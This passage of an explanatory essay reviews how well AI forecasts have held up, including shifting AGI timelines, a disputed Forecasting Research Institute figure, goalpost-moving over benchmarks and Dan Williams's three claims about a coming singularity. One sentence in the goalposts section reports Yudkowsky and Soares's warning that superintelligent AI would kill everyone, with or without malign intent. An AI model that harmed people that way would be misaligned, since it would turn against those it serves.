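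Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders, who have products to sell, were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Todd is not neutral, because he had already argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Still, if he is right, adding some delay to company leaders' predictions gave more accurate forecasts than ignoring them.

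None of this shows who is right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on its resolved questions and their views about long-term risk. In the Epoch survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

### Moving dates

The dates that most forecasts give for AGI have not yet passed, but we can see how the forecasts have changed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters, including users of the prediction site Metaculus. Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. Forecasters who expect to shorten an estimate later should shorten it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they learned too slowly.

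The revisions have not all gone one way, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Other forecasters followed a similar pattern. These changes show how people reacted to a year's news, but they don't show whether the new dates are better.

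Even a precise number may be misinterpreted. The institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the average answer was 23 per cent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that the institute presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

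Estimates of the probability of human extinction have even less support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that no validated method produces these numbers. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel.

### Moving the goalposts

People sometimes learn that a test was bad when a machine passes it, as they did with chess after Deep Blue won. The timing alone therefore proves little when sceptics drop a test as soon as a machine passes it, as enthusiasts often accuse them of doing.

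A machine's passing a test is not by itself a good reason to drop the test. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark had faults, although its own models had done well on it. Critics are moving the goalposts if they say only that the task "turned out not to need intelligence" and cannot say what the machine still lacks.

To be consistent, sceptics who dismiss a test once models pass it must also give up the conclusions they drew from earlier failures. If adding trophies is not evidence of understanding now that models can do it, then GPT-3's mistakes were not evidence of a lack of understanding either. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage largely avoids this problem because it fixed ten tasks and a deadline in advance.

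Enthusiasts can change their criteria too, by making them easier to meet. Musk's deadline for AGI passed at the end of 2025, and within days he announced the singularity, which many people had expected to come after AGI. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, of retreating to a weaker claim. It says they used to predict that AI would develop malign intentions and now insist that it does not matter whether it has any. The change may be a fair clarification, since a system can do great harm without intending it.

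### Williams's three claims

Much of this argument treats belief in a coming singularity as a single position. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits it into three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
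3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. If each claim has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is one in eight.

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, doubts all of these claims but calls his scepticism "responsible" because he accepts that AI is improving rapidly. He does not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or assume that people have abilities no machine could reproduce. Like Thorstad, he thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

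He concedes that the record of forecasts about AI's abilities seems to favour the believers. He cites the 2.3 per cent for the olympiad and a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026, which has held up well. But a scenario remembered because it did well is a small and selected sample. In addition, most of the scored questions about AI concerned tests, which bear only indirectly on the first two claims and hardly at all on the third.

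Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Mounk quotes Williams's view that a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution has begun and will happen much faster. Williams also says no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the believers may be right, and governments should give that possibility a lot of weight. Even a one-in-eight chance would be far too high to ignore.
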